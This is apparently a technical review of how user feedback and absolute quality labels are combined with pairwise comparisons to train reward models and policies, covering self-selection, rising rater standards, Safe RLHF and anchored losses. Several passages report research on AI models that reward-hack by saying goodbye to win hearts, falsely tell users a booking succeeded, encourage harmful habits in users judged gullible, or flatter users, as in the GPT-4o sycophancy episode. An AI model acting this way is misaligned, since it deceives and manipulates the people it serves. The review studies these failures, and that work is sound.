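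Reweighting by topic can't correct for self-selection within a topic, so the method also needs a rough prior estimate of how willing satisfied and dissatisfied users are to click. With that estimate, its error was 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw average. Without it, the versions tested were off by 22 to 33 points. Morandi and Viswanathan explain that many combinations of quality and click rates fit the same counts equally well. The method's result therefore depends heavily on the operator's assumptions. The test also used simulated users, with GPT-4's ratings standing in for true quality, so it doesn't show how well an operator could guess real click rates.

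A developer could avoid much of this guesswork by asking a random sample of users for a verdict and encouraging nearly all of them to answer. Chatbot Arena offers a weaker incentive to answer by revealing the models' names only after the visitor votes. Presumably, that gives people a reason to vote even when neither answer delighted or annoyed them.

The shift does more harm when it differs between kinds of request, because it then distorts the ranking as well as the zero. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's models for social chat, describes this problem in thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. The ratio of positive to negative varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict the label from the type of request alone.

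### Approval without quality

Even if every user clicked, a click would measure only whether the user liked the response. To test the effect of training on this signal, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned real users to one of them.

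| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Users gave more hearts, but the helpfulness score fell. Han and colleagues describe the falls as 4 and 16 percent, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a score learned from comparisons has no natural zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, a drop of 0.25 is noticeable but not severe, since annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time.

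People often gave a heart to end a conversation on a warm note, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The trained models said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight sometimes said "bye" turn after turn when the user's message was unclear. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a higher reward by exploiting a feature that is associated with approval, without giving a better response.

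A heart expresses affection, but a thumbs-up also seems to be a flawed measure of quality. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional conversations and personal writing, and that their reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They often skip it when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a reward model trained on these labels favors long answers over useful questions. It can also credit the latest response for the user's mood in earlier turns.

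Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied a more extreme version of this problem with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with KTO on these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. In one task, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Simulated users tended to mark the model down when it admitted the error. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded.

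In another task, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful habits, such as drug use. Williams and colleagues had some of these users reward the model for encouraging the habit, and described them to the model as gullible or dependent. Even when such users made up only 2 percent of the total, the trained model encouraged their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change.

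Two attempted remedies helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, however, the trained model tried to talk users out of booking instead of lying that bookings had succeeded, and this was harder for the filter to catch.

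All the users in the study were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose which behavior those users would reward. The study therefore shows how a model can exploit bad feedback, but not how common such feedback is.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal and had changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. Its early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and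 that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. The episode is evidence against relying on thumbs data, but it doesn't isolate that data's effect.

OpenAI missed the problem before release partly because its tests relied on similar feedback. It had tried the update on a small group of users and looked at measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. The results were good, as one would expect if training had made the model better at earning approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

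More recent data suggest that approval and users' interests can also diverge in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. The researchers measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and some of these users may have knowingly wanted to hand over a decision. Still, a thumbs-up in such a conversation is weak evidence that the response was good.

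The proposed remedies mostly limit the influence of approval. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* uses predicted thumbs-up only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses when selecting training examples, and doesn't optimize for it directly with reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues got fewer side effects with the smaller weight. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would allow a goodbye when the user is leaving. This is especially sensible when responses are poor, because an unhelpful response would then get no reward for being charming.

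In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The company later promised to block releases over problems such as flattery even when user tests look good. Long-term measures better match what developers want, but they are harder to connect to a single response. Han and colleagues warn that signals such as whether a user comes back are much harder to model than a heart reaction.

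### A standard that moves

Even verdicts from a representative group of users who judged only quality could change meaning if those users became harder to please. The best evidence comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, in which Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 1,260,967 votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes between *frozen* models, meaning dated releases that the vendor doesn't update and open models with fixed weights.

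For the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and averaged 17.1 percent over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, on average 5.3 months apart. The share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain this with a simple threshold model. A voter sees two answers of perceived quality $q_a$ and $q_b$, and rejects both if

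$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

where $r$ is the voter's acceptability threshold. Rejections can rise because the threshold goes up or because voters look more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers $q_a$ and $q_b$. The researchers count both as voters becoming pickier, and their data can't separate the two. Rejections can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with pickiness. Voters might ask harder questions, a company might run the same model with different settings, or the website might change.

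To test these alternatives, they repeated the estimate on different subsets of votes and with different controls:

| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for language, topic and difficulty of prompts | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
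| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by date of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise appears in every row, so none of the measured alternatives accounts for it. Answer length stayed stable, which is evidence against hidden changes in settings, because a new system prompt or length limit would often change how much a model writes. The last three rows show that the voters changed. The same people became harsher, and newcomers had higher standards than earlier newcomers, presumably because they had already used better models elsewhere. Voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher on the next pair, which suggests that standards rise gradually with experience.

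The main remaining doubt is whether the prompts changed. The data contain no text, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu had to rely on an AI model's difficulty tags, and voters may have learned to ask questions that models get wrong in ways the tags don't capture. Among prompts that many people had submitted, the rise was 1.61 points, but there were too few votes to rule out no change. The data also identify voters by network address, which several people can share. Even so, the rise on easy prompts and among repeat voters makes higher standards the most likely explanation.

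The ranking of models held steady while rejections rose. In 2024, which accounts for 92 percent of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13), while "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, but few people were voting then, and they were judging a small set of early models.

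The reject-all model predicts this pattern because a higher threshold lowers both responses' scores by the same amount. Under the formula that Frick and colleagues used for "both bad" votes, a rise from 15.5 to 23.3 percent corresponds to a drop of roughly 0.50 in both scores. A response that half of voters would have accepted at the start would be acceptable to only about 38 percent five months later.

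Rising standards can hide progress. By the usual rating formula, a model drawn from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78 percent against one drawn from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" rose from 19.4 to 20.6 percent. A developer who looked only at that share would conclude the models hadn't improved. Pooling labels from both dates to train a reward model has a similar problem, because users judged the newer responses by a stricter standard.

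Frozen models can also be used to correct for changes over time. If voters reject an unchanged model more often this month than last, the cause must be something other than the model. To correct a model's results, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include that model and subtracted it. Suppose rejections of a model's pairs rise by 7 points over four months, while rejections of pairs of other frozen models rise by 6. That leaves 1 point to be explained by something specific to that model.

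The correction was tested on 18 frozen models, which should show no trend in rejections once it is applied. Before the correction, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18 models, and the rise was significant for 17 of them. Afterwards, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the correction works well on average but not for every model.

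A developer collecting training data could include the same old prompts and responses in every round of labeling. Chen, Zheng and Zhu note that fixed responses would be a stricter reference than frozen models, which still receive new prompts. They also recommend recording the date of each verdict and asking for both a forced choice and a separate judgment of whether each answer is acceptable. That would separate how people rank answers, which is stable, from their threshold for an acceptable answer, which moves. But developers may not want to remove all of the drift, because if people now need better answers, a product has to meet the current standard.

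Over a short period, drift in users' standards probably distorts labels less than self-selection does. A drift of 1.71 points a month has little effect on labels collected within a few weeks, but if dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to click, a true satisfaction rate of 80 percent appears as 29 percent. Drift matters more when a developer reuses labels from several years or keeps the same threshold for a long time. The Arena data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards have kept rising at the same pace.

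### Whether a thumbs-down is more reliable

A developer looking for poor responses mainly needs the negative labels to be right. OpenAI defended thumbs data by saying that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", and some evidence suggests that negative labels reflect quality more reliably than positive ones. The problems with goodbyes, flattery and risky conversations all involve people approving of responses that perhaps didn't deserve it.

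Han and colleagues also compared feedback on a user's first day with whether that person was still active in the second week. A thumbs-up share 10 percentage points higher went with 5 percent higher odds of staying. The same difference in hearts went with 8 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds. So thumbs-down was at least as closely linked to leaving as thumbs-up was to staying. These are correlations, and staying with a chatbot doesn't prove that its answers are good.

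People can also give a thumbs-down to a good response they don't want to hear. The simulated users in the booking task did this when the model honestly reported an error. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalized proper refusals of unsafe requests, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. That model learned from the absence of hearts rather than from thumbs-downs, but users may well give refusals a thumbs-down too. A developer could have a second judge check negative labels on refusals and bad news before training on them.

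The other faults don't clearly favor thumbs-down labels. If dissatisfied users click more often, thumbs-down labels are more plentiful, but their share of all clicks exaggerates how often the model fails. When users' standards rise, a response they rejected in 2023 would probably still fail today, while one they accepted then might not pass. Old thumbs-down labels should remain more reliable than old thumbs-up labels for a developer who wants to meet today's standard.

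None of these studies checked real thumbs-down labels against an independent judgment of quality. For now, the case for using these labels to find prompts where a model may be failing is stronger than the case for using the share of thumbs-down to decide how good a response has to be.

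## Combining comparisons with absolute labels

A developer who collects absolute labels as well as comparisons can learn how good each response is, in addition to which of two is better. In the routing puzzle, an annotator could mark the routes of length 5 and 6 as wrong and still record that the shorter one is closer to the right answer. Training on both kinds of data can then lower both routes' scores while keeping the shorter route's score higher.

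How much each signal adds depends on the labels. If one response is good and the other is bad, the labels already imply the order, and the comparison is mostly a check. If both are good, the comparison shows which one to favor, though ignoring it does little harm. If both are bad, as in the routing puzzle, training needs both signals.

Comparisons add information even when the ratings are finer. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated each response on a five-point scale before comparing the two. Wang and colleagues found that when both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. They also found that Bradley–Terry models trained on comparisons derived from the ratings were comparatively weak.

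### One loss for both signals

A reward model can learn from both signals through a loss with a pairwise term and a good-or-bad term for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) - \log\sigma(s_w r_w) - \log\sigma(s_l r_l)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $s$ is +1 for a response marked good and −1 for one marked bad. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores and not on their absolute level. The other two terms set that level by training $\sigma(r)$ to predict the label, so a score of zero means an even chance of a good label.

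Suppose the scores are (2, 1) and the annotator marks both responses bad. The slopes of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_w} = -\sigma(-1) + \sigma(2) = -0.27 + 0.88 = 0.61$$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_l} = \sigma(-1) + \sigma(1) = 0.27 + 0.73 = 1.00$$

A training step of size 1 moves each score against its slope and gives (1.39, 0.00), so both scores fall and the gap between them widens from 1 to 1.39. The comparison alone would give (2.27, 0.73), which raises the score of a bad response. The labels alone would give (1.12, 0.27), which narrows the gap to 0.85.

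The table shows the push on the chosen and the rejected score for every combination of labels.

| Label of chosen / rejected | Push from (0, 0) | Push from (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Good / good | +1.00, 0.00 | +0.39, 0.00 |
| Good / bad | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.39, −1.00 |
| Bad / bad | 0.00, −1.00 | −0.61, −1.00 |
| Bad / good | 0.00, 0.00 | −0.61, 0.00 |

When both scores in a weak pair start at zero, only the rejected response's score falls. The chosen response's score doesn't change, because the credit for winning exactly cancels the penalty for being bad. If the chosen response already has a high score, as in the right-hand column, the penalty is larger than the credit, so its score falls too.

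### The Safe RLHF cost model

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used a loss of this kind to train a *cost model*, which scores how harmful a response is. Their annotators first judged each response by itself, marking it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then ranked the responses to each prompt for harmlessness and, separately, for helpfulness. The loss for the cost $C$ is

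$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the *more harmful* response, and $s$ is +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. Two harmful responses should therefore both get positive costs, and the worse one should get the higher cost.

Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are Bradley–Terry comparisons too. They imagine a response $y_0$ exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful, with a cost of zero. A "harmful" label then means that the response is judged more harmful than $y_0$, which has probability $\sigma(C(x,y) - 0)$. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because only its cost enters the formula. This imagined response has the same function as Rho and Lee's reject-all option.

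Over three rounds of training, the cost model put 85 to 96 percent of test responses on the correct side of zero but ranked only 74 to 76 percent of pairs correctly. So it predicted whether a response was harmful more reliably than which of two responses was more harmful, presumably because many pairs differ little in harm.

A cost with a meaningful zero allows a kind of policy training that comparisons alone don't support. Dai and colleagues trained the policy to solve

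$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le -d$$

where $R$ is a separate reward for helpfulness. The limit $-d$ was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Training weighs the cost against the reward with a multiplier $\lambda$, which rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. The simpler alternative is to maximize $R - \nu C$ with a fixed weight $\nu$. That method has no use for the zero, since adding a constant to every cost doesn't change which policy is best.

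Dai and colleagues compared fixed weights with an adjustable multiplier, using GPT-4 to judge the results against the original 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. They tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did. They also replaced the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier, using its output before the logistic function as the cost, and this reduced harm much less. These results suggest that the policy benefits from both signals, though in neither test did the researchers separately examine prompts where every response was harmful.

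After three rounds, human annotators judged 2.45 percent of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08 percent. This drop can't be attributed to the joint loss alone, because each round also brought new preference data, and from the second round researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Other work has since built on *Safe RLHF*, including *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the same constrained training to multimodal models.

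One weakness is that the limit applies to the average cost. Nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +10 average −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3 even though one response is very harmful. Dai and colleagues started from a limit on every response, but switched to the average because that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes the pairwise term. When both responses are harmless, the loss still favors a higher cost for the less safe one, and the paper gives examples of safe responses that the Safe RLHF cost model scored at 0.70 and 0.80, on the unsafe side. The loss doesn't require this error, since costs of −2 and −3 satisfy all three terms. But the pairwise term pushes the less safe response's cost up while its label term pushes it down. When both costs are zero, the two pushes cancel, as they do for the chosen response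 in a weak pair. To avoid this problem, the paper trains a cost model on labels by supervised learning, but this loses the order among harmful responses.

Meta's safety data for *Llama 2* included safety labels as well as preferences, so it could also support a joint loss. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict and a single model may not score both well.

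### Training in stages and averaging models

With enough ratings, a developer can train on ratings and comparisons one after the other. Wang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2-Preference, which has about 7,000 pairs of responses with both kinds of label. This let them fairly compare a reward model trained to predict ratings with a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons. All versions started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model and were scored as percentages on RewardBench.

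| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons only, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons only, loss multiplied by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with ordinary loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with strength-multiplied loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well alone, provided that the loss used the strength of each preference. Training on ratings first and comparisons second did slightly better than either. For the last row, Wang and colleagues extended the change in the network's weights between the two stages by a factor of 1.52, which they chose by search. The gains are small, and a score near 93 on RewardBench's 2,985 test items has a sampling error of roughly half a point. Adding comparisons with the ordinary loss didn't help.

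The best version ranked first among more than 140 reward models on RewardBench on October 1, 2024. That ranking is now only of historical interest because RewardBench has a harder successor, RewardBench 2. Wang and colleagues also used the model to train a policy with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. The policy's score on the Arena Hard benchmark rose from 55.7 to 85.0. PPO, another reinforcement learning method, reached only 58.6 with the same reward model. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered a great deal, and the rise to 85.0 is weak evidence for combining the signals.

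Training in stages also has a serious drawback when both responses in a pair are poor, because it improves the ranking but the scores no longer show how good each response is. The ratings-only model usually gives scores between 0 and 4, with 0 for an unhelpful response and 4 for a perfect one. The second stage uses a Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't keep scores on that scale. The final model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.50 to 2.65, and Wang and colleagues warn that a score is only meaningful when compared with those of other responses to the same prompt. They recommend the ratings-only model for filtering data by an absolute threshold. A developer who wants to detect failures should therefore keep that model or include the ratings in the second stage's loss.

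A third approach is to train a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and average their scores. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated control tasks with six kinds of artificial feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The averaged model matched the best single kind of feedback on a task where a two-legged "half cheetah" had to run, but on another task, walking on two legs, it did no better than the average single kind and sometimes worse. Weighting each model by its estimated certainty didn't solve the problem.

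In earlier trials on the cheetah task, combinations that left out corrections, the weakest kind of feedback on that task, generally did better. Merging can therefore help, but including a poor signal can make the result worse. Because the models' outputs had different ranges, Metz and colleagues first had to rescale them, subtracting each model's running average score and dividing by its standard deviation. This is a sensible way to make scores comparable, but subtracting the average also removes the zero point that ratings supply. A language-model developer who averaged a rating model with a Bradley–Terry model this way could lose the information that the ratings were meant to add.

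### Putting the level into the policy loss

Methods that skip the reward model can use the absolute quality level directly to decide whether the chosen response should become more or less likely. DPO doesn't determine this, because it only trains the model to increase the chosen response's likelihood relative to the rejected one's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which chosen responses typically deserve 8 out of 10 and rejected ones 6. A model whose own answers deserve 9 could get worse if training made the chosen responses more likely.

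Their method, *anchored preference optimization* (APO), comes in two main versions. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ now standing for the implicit rewards from DPO, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Apart from a constant, it is KTO's loss with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. APO-down is meant for pairs in which even the chosen response is worse than what the model would write. Its first term makes the chosen response less likely, and its second term widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

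At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero, so APO-down's two pushes on the chosen response cancel and only the rejected response's log-probability falls. The joint reward loss produces the same pattern for a weak pair. By the time the rejected response's reward has dropped to −1, the push to widen the gap has weakened, so the chosen response's log-probability also falls. The pushes on the chosen and rejected log-probabilities are then $-0.05\beta$ and $-0.20\beta$, respectively.

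D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also derive a paired version of KTO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO-pair}} = -\sigma(r_w - z) - \sigma(z - r_l)$$

The reference point $z$ is never negative, so this loss pushes the chosen response's reward above zero. According to the paper, this can damage a strong model trained on weaker responses.

To test the idea, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. In the first, other models wrote both responses to each prompt, and about 80 percent of the chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama 3. In the second, Llama 3 wrote both responses and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one. In the third, GPT-4-turbo lightly revised Llama 3's response, and the revision became the chosen response. In the fourth, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch. The table gives the change in points on MixEval-Hard,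 a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

| Dataset | DPO | KTO-pair | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from other, mostly weaker models | −0.74 | −2.89 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| Both from Llama 3 | +0.56 | −0.51 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| Llama 3's response and a revision | −1.68 | +0.79 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| Llama 3's response and a new one by GPT-4-turbo | −6.94 | −5.21 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

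The first and third rows fit the theory. Lowering the probability of both responses worked best when the chosen ones were mostly worse than the model's own, and did considerable harm when they were better. The second row is less clear. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero because it produced the best single checkpoint, a gain of 4.65 points, but APO-down did better on average. The fourth row is an exception to their rule. The chosen responses came from a stronger model, yet all four methods made Llama 3 worse, and imitating the chosen responses worked better. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that the two responses differed in too many ways unrelated to quality, so the losses rewarded those differences. Each figure comes from one training run, and scores on a second set of questions were less extreme, so only the large differences are convincing.

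Choosing one version of APO for a whole dataset is crude when the dataset contains both good and weak pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model to choose the version for each pair, but they leave this for future work.

Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, do vary the loss from pair to pair. They used GPT-4's ratings to call a response accepted if it scored at least 7 out of 10, rejected if it scored below 4, and partially accepted in between. Their method maximizes

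$$\alpha \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \gamma \log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \eta \log\big(1 - \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

The first term imitates the chosen response, the second widens the gap, and the third suppresses the rejected response. Here $r$ is a version of the implicit reward that needs no reference model. The weights depend on the labels:

| Labels of the pair | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
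| Both accepted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One accepted, one rejected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both partially accepted | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both rejected | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For a weak pair, training pushes down the response ranked worse and leaves the better one alone, much as the joint loss does when the starting score is zero.

The gradient of the third term with respect to a response's log-probability has magnitude $\pi/(1-\pi)$. This is 1 when $\pi = 0.5$, but practically zero when $\pi$ is the probability of a whole response, since even a short paragraph has a tiny chance of appearing word for word. The term is therefore useful only when $\pi$ is something like an average probability per token, as in ORPO, one of the methods DPL builds on.

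In a test on general instructions with a small Phi-3 model, GPT-4o rated the answers of six methods side by side. The better version of DPL won 21.3 percent of the time and KTO 17.1 percent. KTO was slightly ahead on safety. Nath and colleagues set the weights by intuition and a limited search, and their main comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rule for rejected pairs.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, let the policy learn an anchor $a(x)$ for each prompt:

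$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UAPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - a(x)\big) - \log\sigma\big(a(x) - r_l\big)$$

The learned anchor resembles an acceptability threshold, but training always places it between the chosen and the rejected response. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the anchor is halfway between the two rewards. Two wrong routes would therefore end up on opposite sides of the anchor, with the route of length 5 counted as good. A learned anchor can't replace an absolute label, because the loss contains only comparisons. On Arena Hard, UAPO also scored lower than DPO with a Mistral model (11.1 against 13.4) and with Llama 3 (32.1 against 33.9), and slightly higher with Gemma 2 (58.8 against 58.4).

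### Acceptable to people or better than the model

These methods differ in what the level measures. DPL and the Safe RLHF cost model use the same standard for every model being trained, while APO compares a response with the model's own. Suppose a weak model usually answers the routing puzzle with a route of length 8. The route of length 5 is wrong, so its absolute label would be negative, but APO-zero would make it more likely because it is much better than the model's usual answer.

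D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that desirability is inherently relative to the model, because a response that improves a weak model could harm a strong one. This makes sense when the goal is to raise average quality. A developer can also apply the rule without absolute labels, by checking whether an ordinary reward model scores the chosen response above the average of the policy's own samples for that prompt. This works because the reward model's constant for the prompt cancels in the comparison.

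But a response can be better than the model's usual output and still be unfit to show to users. If partial progress has no value, as with a program that must pass its tests, raising the probability of a better failure may only make the policy produce that failure more often. Absolute labels are safer in that case. APO's rule is more useful when a better failure is a step toward success, and Yao and colleagues' gains from training on pairs of wrong responses suggest that it can be. No experiment covered here compares the two rules on the same weak pairs.

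### When the signals conflict

Sometimes the labels contradict the ranking, with the chosen response marked bad and the rejected one marked good. The joint loss for such a pair is lowest when both scores are zero, so training on it pulls both scores toward the threshold and gives the model no information about which response is better. A few such errors do limited damage, but systematic contradictions would blur the boundary between good and bad.

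Comparisons and absolute labels are likely to contradict each other systematically when they measure different things. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and the other gives a well-organized answer. The second is more helpful but also harmful, so a helpfulness ranking and a safety label would pull a single score in opposite directions. To avoid this, they paired the safety labels with a separate ranking for harmlessness. The same problem can arise when trained annotators make the comparisons and the labels come from users who click a thumbs-up because they liked the tone.

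Even when comparisons and labels agree on which response is better, they can be on different scales. The joint loss assumes that a gap of one point means the same thing in both. Suppose 60 percent of people would accept one response, 50 percent would accept another, and 95 percent prefer the first. The acceptance rates imply scores of 0.41 and 0, a gap of 0.41, but the preference implies a gap of 2.94. With these shares as soft labels, the joint loss is lowest at scores of about 0.99 and −0.53. These scores predict the wrong acceptance rates, 73 and 37 percent, and the wrong preference, 82 percent. The ranking is still correct, but the second response now looks clearly unacceptable. A developer could reduce this distortion by predicting the label with $\sigma(ar + b)$ and learning the positive scale $a$ and the shift $b$ from the data. The threshold for acceptability would then be at $r =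 -b/a$ instead of zero.

The weights also matter because they affect how training changes the scores of a weak pair. For example, a pair might have scores of (2, 1) and both responses marked bad, with both label terms in the joint loss multiplied by a weight $w$. If $w$ is below 0.31, the chosen response's score rises because the credit for winning outweighs the penalty for being bad. If $w$ is above 3.6, the gap shrinks because the labels push the higher score down harder than the lower one. Between these values, both scores fall and the gap widens. Dai and colleagues weighted all the terms equally ($w = 1$), which is within this range.

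The range shifts as the scores change. From scores of (0, 0), the chosen response falls only if $w$ is above 1, so no fixed weight guarantees that every bad response falls at every step. The amounts of data also matter. With a million thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels and 10,000 comparisons, a simple sum over all the data would give the comparisons almost no influence. Averaging each term over its own data before applying the weights would prevent that.

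## Whether to keep, down-weight or discard pairs of poor responses

The simplest way to limit the influence of weak pairs is to down-weight or discard them while keeping the same loss function. Two studies from 2025 found that models learn much more from pairs with good chosen responses than from pairs with poor ones, which supports discarding the pairs with poor chosen responses. A third study from that year trained the same model on responses from weak models and matched the results of training on one of the best open datasets. These findings conflict less than they seem to, mostly because each study uses "weak" in a different sense.

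### The weighted loss

Give each pair $i$ a weight $w_i \ge 0$ and write $\Delta_i$ for its score gap. The weighted loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \log\sigma(\Delta_i)$$

If every weight is 1, the formula gives the ordinary loss. A weight of 0 discards the pair, and the remaining pairs gain influence because the formula divides by the total weight. A weak pair with a weight of 0.2 still pushes the chosen response up relative to the rejected one, whereas an anchored loss can push both down.

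Confidence weights depend on how sure the annotator was. To target poor responses, a developer can use the best score in the set, the worst score, the gap between them, or some property of the prompt. These rules can give different results, as the following example with scores from 0 to 9 shows.

| Scores (chosen, rejected) | Keep if chosen ≥ 8 | Keep if rejected ≥ 5 | Keep if gap ≤ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
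| (9, 7) | keep | keep | keep |
| (9, 2) | keep | discard | discard |
| (6, 5) | discard | keep | keep |
| (3, 2) | discard | discard | keep |

Only the first two rules remove the pair in which both responses are terrible. The rule based on the worst score also removes (9, 2), which contains an excellent response. The filtering experiments below all use weights of 0 or 1, so they don't show whether a weight in between would work better.

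### The case for discarding weak pairs

The most direct test is in *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the design of a preference dataset affects DPO. The researchers started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions by imitation but not yet trained on preferences. A larger Llama model scored responses from 17 language models on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers sorted pairs into three groups by the chosen response's score (8 or more, 7, and 6 or less), keeping the distribution of score gaps between chosen and rejected responses the same in each group.

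Training on the highest group beat training on the lowest by 9.35 points overall and by 17.1 points on Arena Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult user requests. The gaps were matched, so a larger gap can't explain the result. He and colleagues suggest that low-scoring pairs amplify noise from poor responses, but they didn't measure how often the preference labels were wrong in each group.

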